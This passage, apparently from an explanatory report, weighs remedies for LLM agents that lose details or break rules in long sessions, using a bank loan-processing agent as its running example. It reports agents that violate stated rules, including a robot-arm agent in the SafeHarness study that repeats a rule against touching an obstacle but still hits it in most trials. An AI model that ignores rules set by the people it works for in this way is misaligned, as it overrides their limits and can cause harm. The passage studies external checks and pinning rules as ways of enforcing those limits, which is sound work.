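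Removing text helped only the weaker models in Arjmandi's work, even though Arjmandi knew which text the answers needed. A bank that filters a new loan file does not know which text it needs, and dropping the surveyor's remark could do more harm than leaving the clutter in. An outdated tax return is safer to remove, provided that no rule refers to it.

The remedies for rule violations need fewer resources and have stronger evidence behind them. Repeating the specific rule prevented most violations in Shen and colleagues' long sessions, and pinning eliminated violations in Chen's compaction tests.

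#### Notes that an agent can search

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can use searchable notes instead of repeatedly compacting a session. Each new summary builds on the last, so a detail left out of one is missing from later ones. Notes can preserve the original wording until the agent needs it.

E-mem offers some indirect support, since it also keeps old text outside the context and retrieves it on demand. When the memory grew from one conversation to five, E-mem's F1 score fell from 54.2 to 51.8, while a standard search-based system's score fell from 44.8 to 33.7.

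These results are about facts, and rules are harder because the agent has to search for them at the right moment. An agent that needs the applicant's income will look for it, but one about to send a letter may have no reason to search for a rule against sending letters. Searchable notes could therefore plausibly help with lost details, but they are a poor substitute for pinning rules.

#### Code that calculates and code that checks

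Code is a promising way to combine many features, but Garnelo and Czarnecki did not let Claude run any, so their tests don't show how much it would have improved Claude's results. In the loan case, a program could compare the two income figures and take the lower one, or calculate the share of income that goes to debt. The model would still have to read the figures correctly from the documents.

More direct evidence supports checking by program. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that control a robot arm by writing code. The prompt included a rule against touching an obstacle. The agent repeated this rule in its reasoning but still hit the obstacle in most trials.

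The researchers then added tools that plan a route, check it against the obstacle's position and require a new route if the check fails. With GPT-6 Astra, the share of trials without a collision rose from 34.4% to 91.9%, and task success rose from 50.0% to 81.2%. The tools store the obstacle's position outside the context, so a long session can't dilute or delete it. They also helped the agent choose better routes and grips, so the gain did not come from the check alone. Xu and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to the agent's failure to prioritize the rule when planning, but this kind of check works whatever the cause.

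A program can enforce only what someone has defined precisely. In HiMAP-Travel, the program checked for repeated restaurants, and almost no plan had one, but only about a third of plans satisfied the travellers' house rules for rooms, which it did not check. The bank could easily write a program that holds every letter until a loan officer confirms it, but no simple program can check whether the model gave enough weight to the state of the roof.

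#### Where to divide

How much dividing a task helps depends heavily on the pipeline's design. Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models processed investors' transactions using long price tables. A pipeline designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost 16% more than the single-agent baseline, which took a vote among several answers. Automatically generated pipelines gained at most 6.6 points and cost roughly two to five times as much. GPT-4o gained only half a point from the expert design, probably because it made too many errors even with a short context.

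The expert pipeline gave each investor a fresh context, and the bank could do the same for each applicant. Its applicants are independent, so the sessions would have no notes to pass on and almost no handoff overhead. Anchan and Sen attribute the benefit in such cases to the fresh context, not the second agent, so one agent that clears its context between applicants would do equally well. If the rules stay in the system message, the agent would start each case with all of them and avoid the compaction at the sixth applicant.

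Dividing the work on a single applicant is harder to justify. The loan prompt has only about 17,000 tokens, and a frontier model can usually find what it needs in a prompt of that size. Three handoffs could lose information, while the harm they would avoid from the longer prompt may be close to zero. The bank could measure that harm by running the same past applications with and without the documents that a given question doesn't need.
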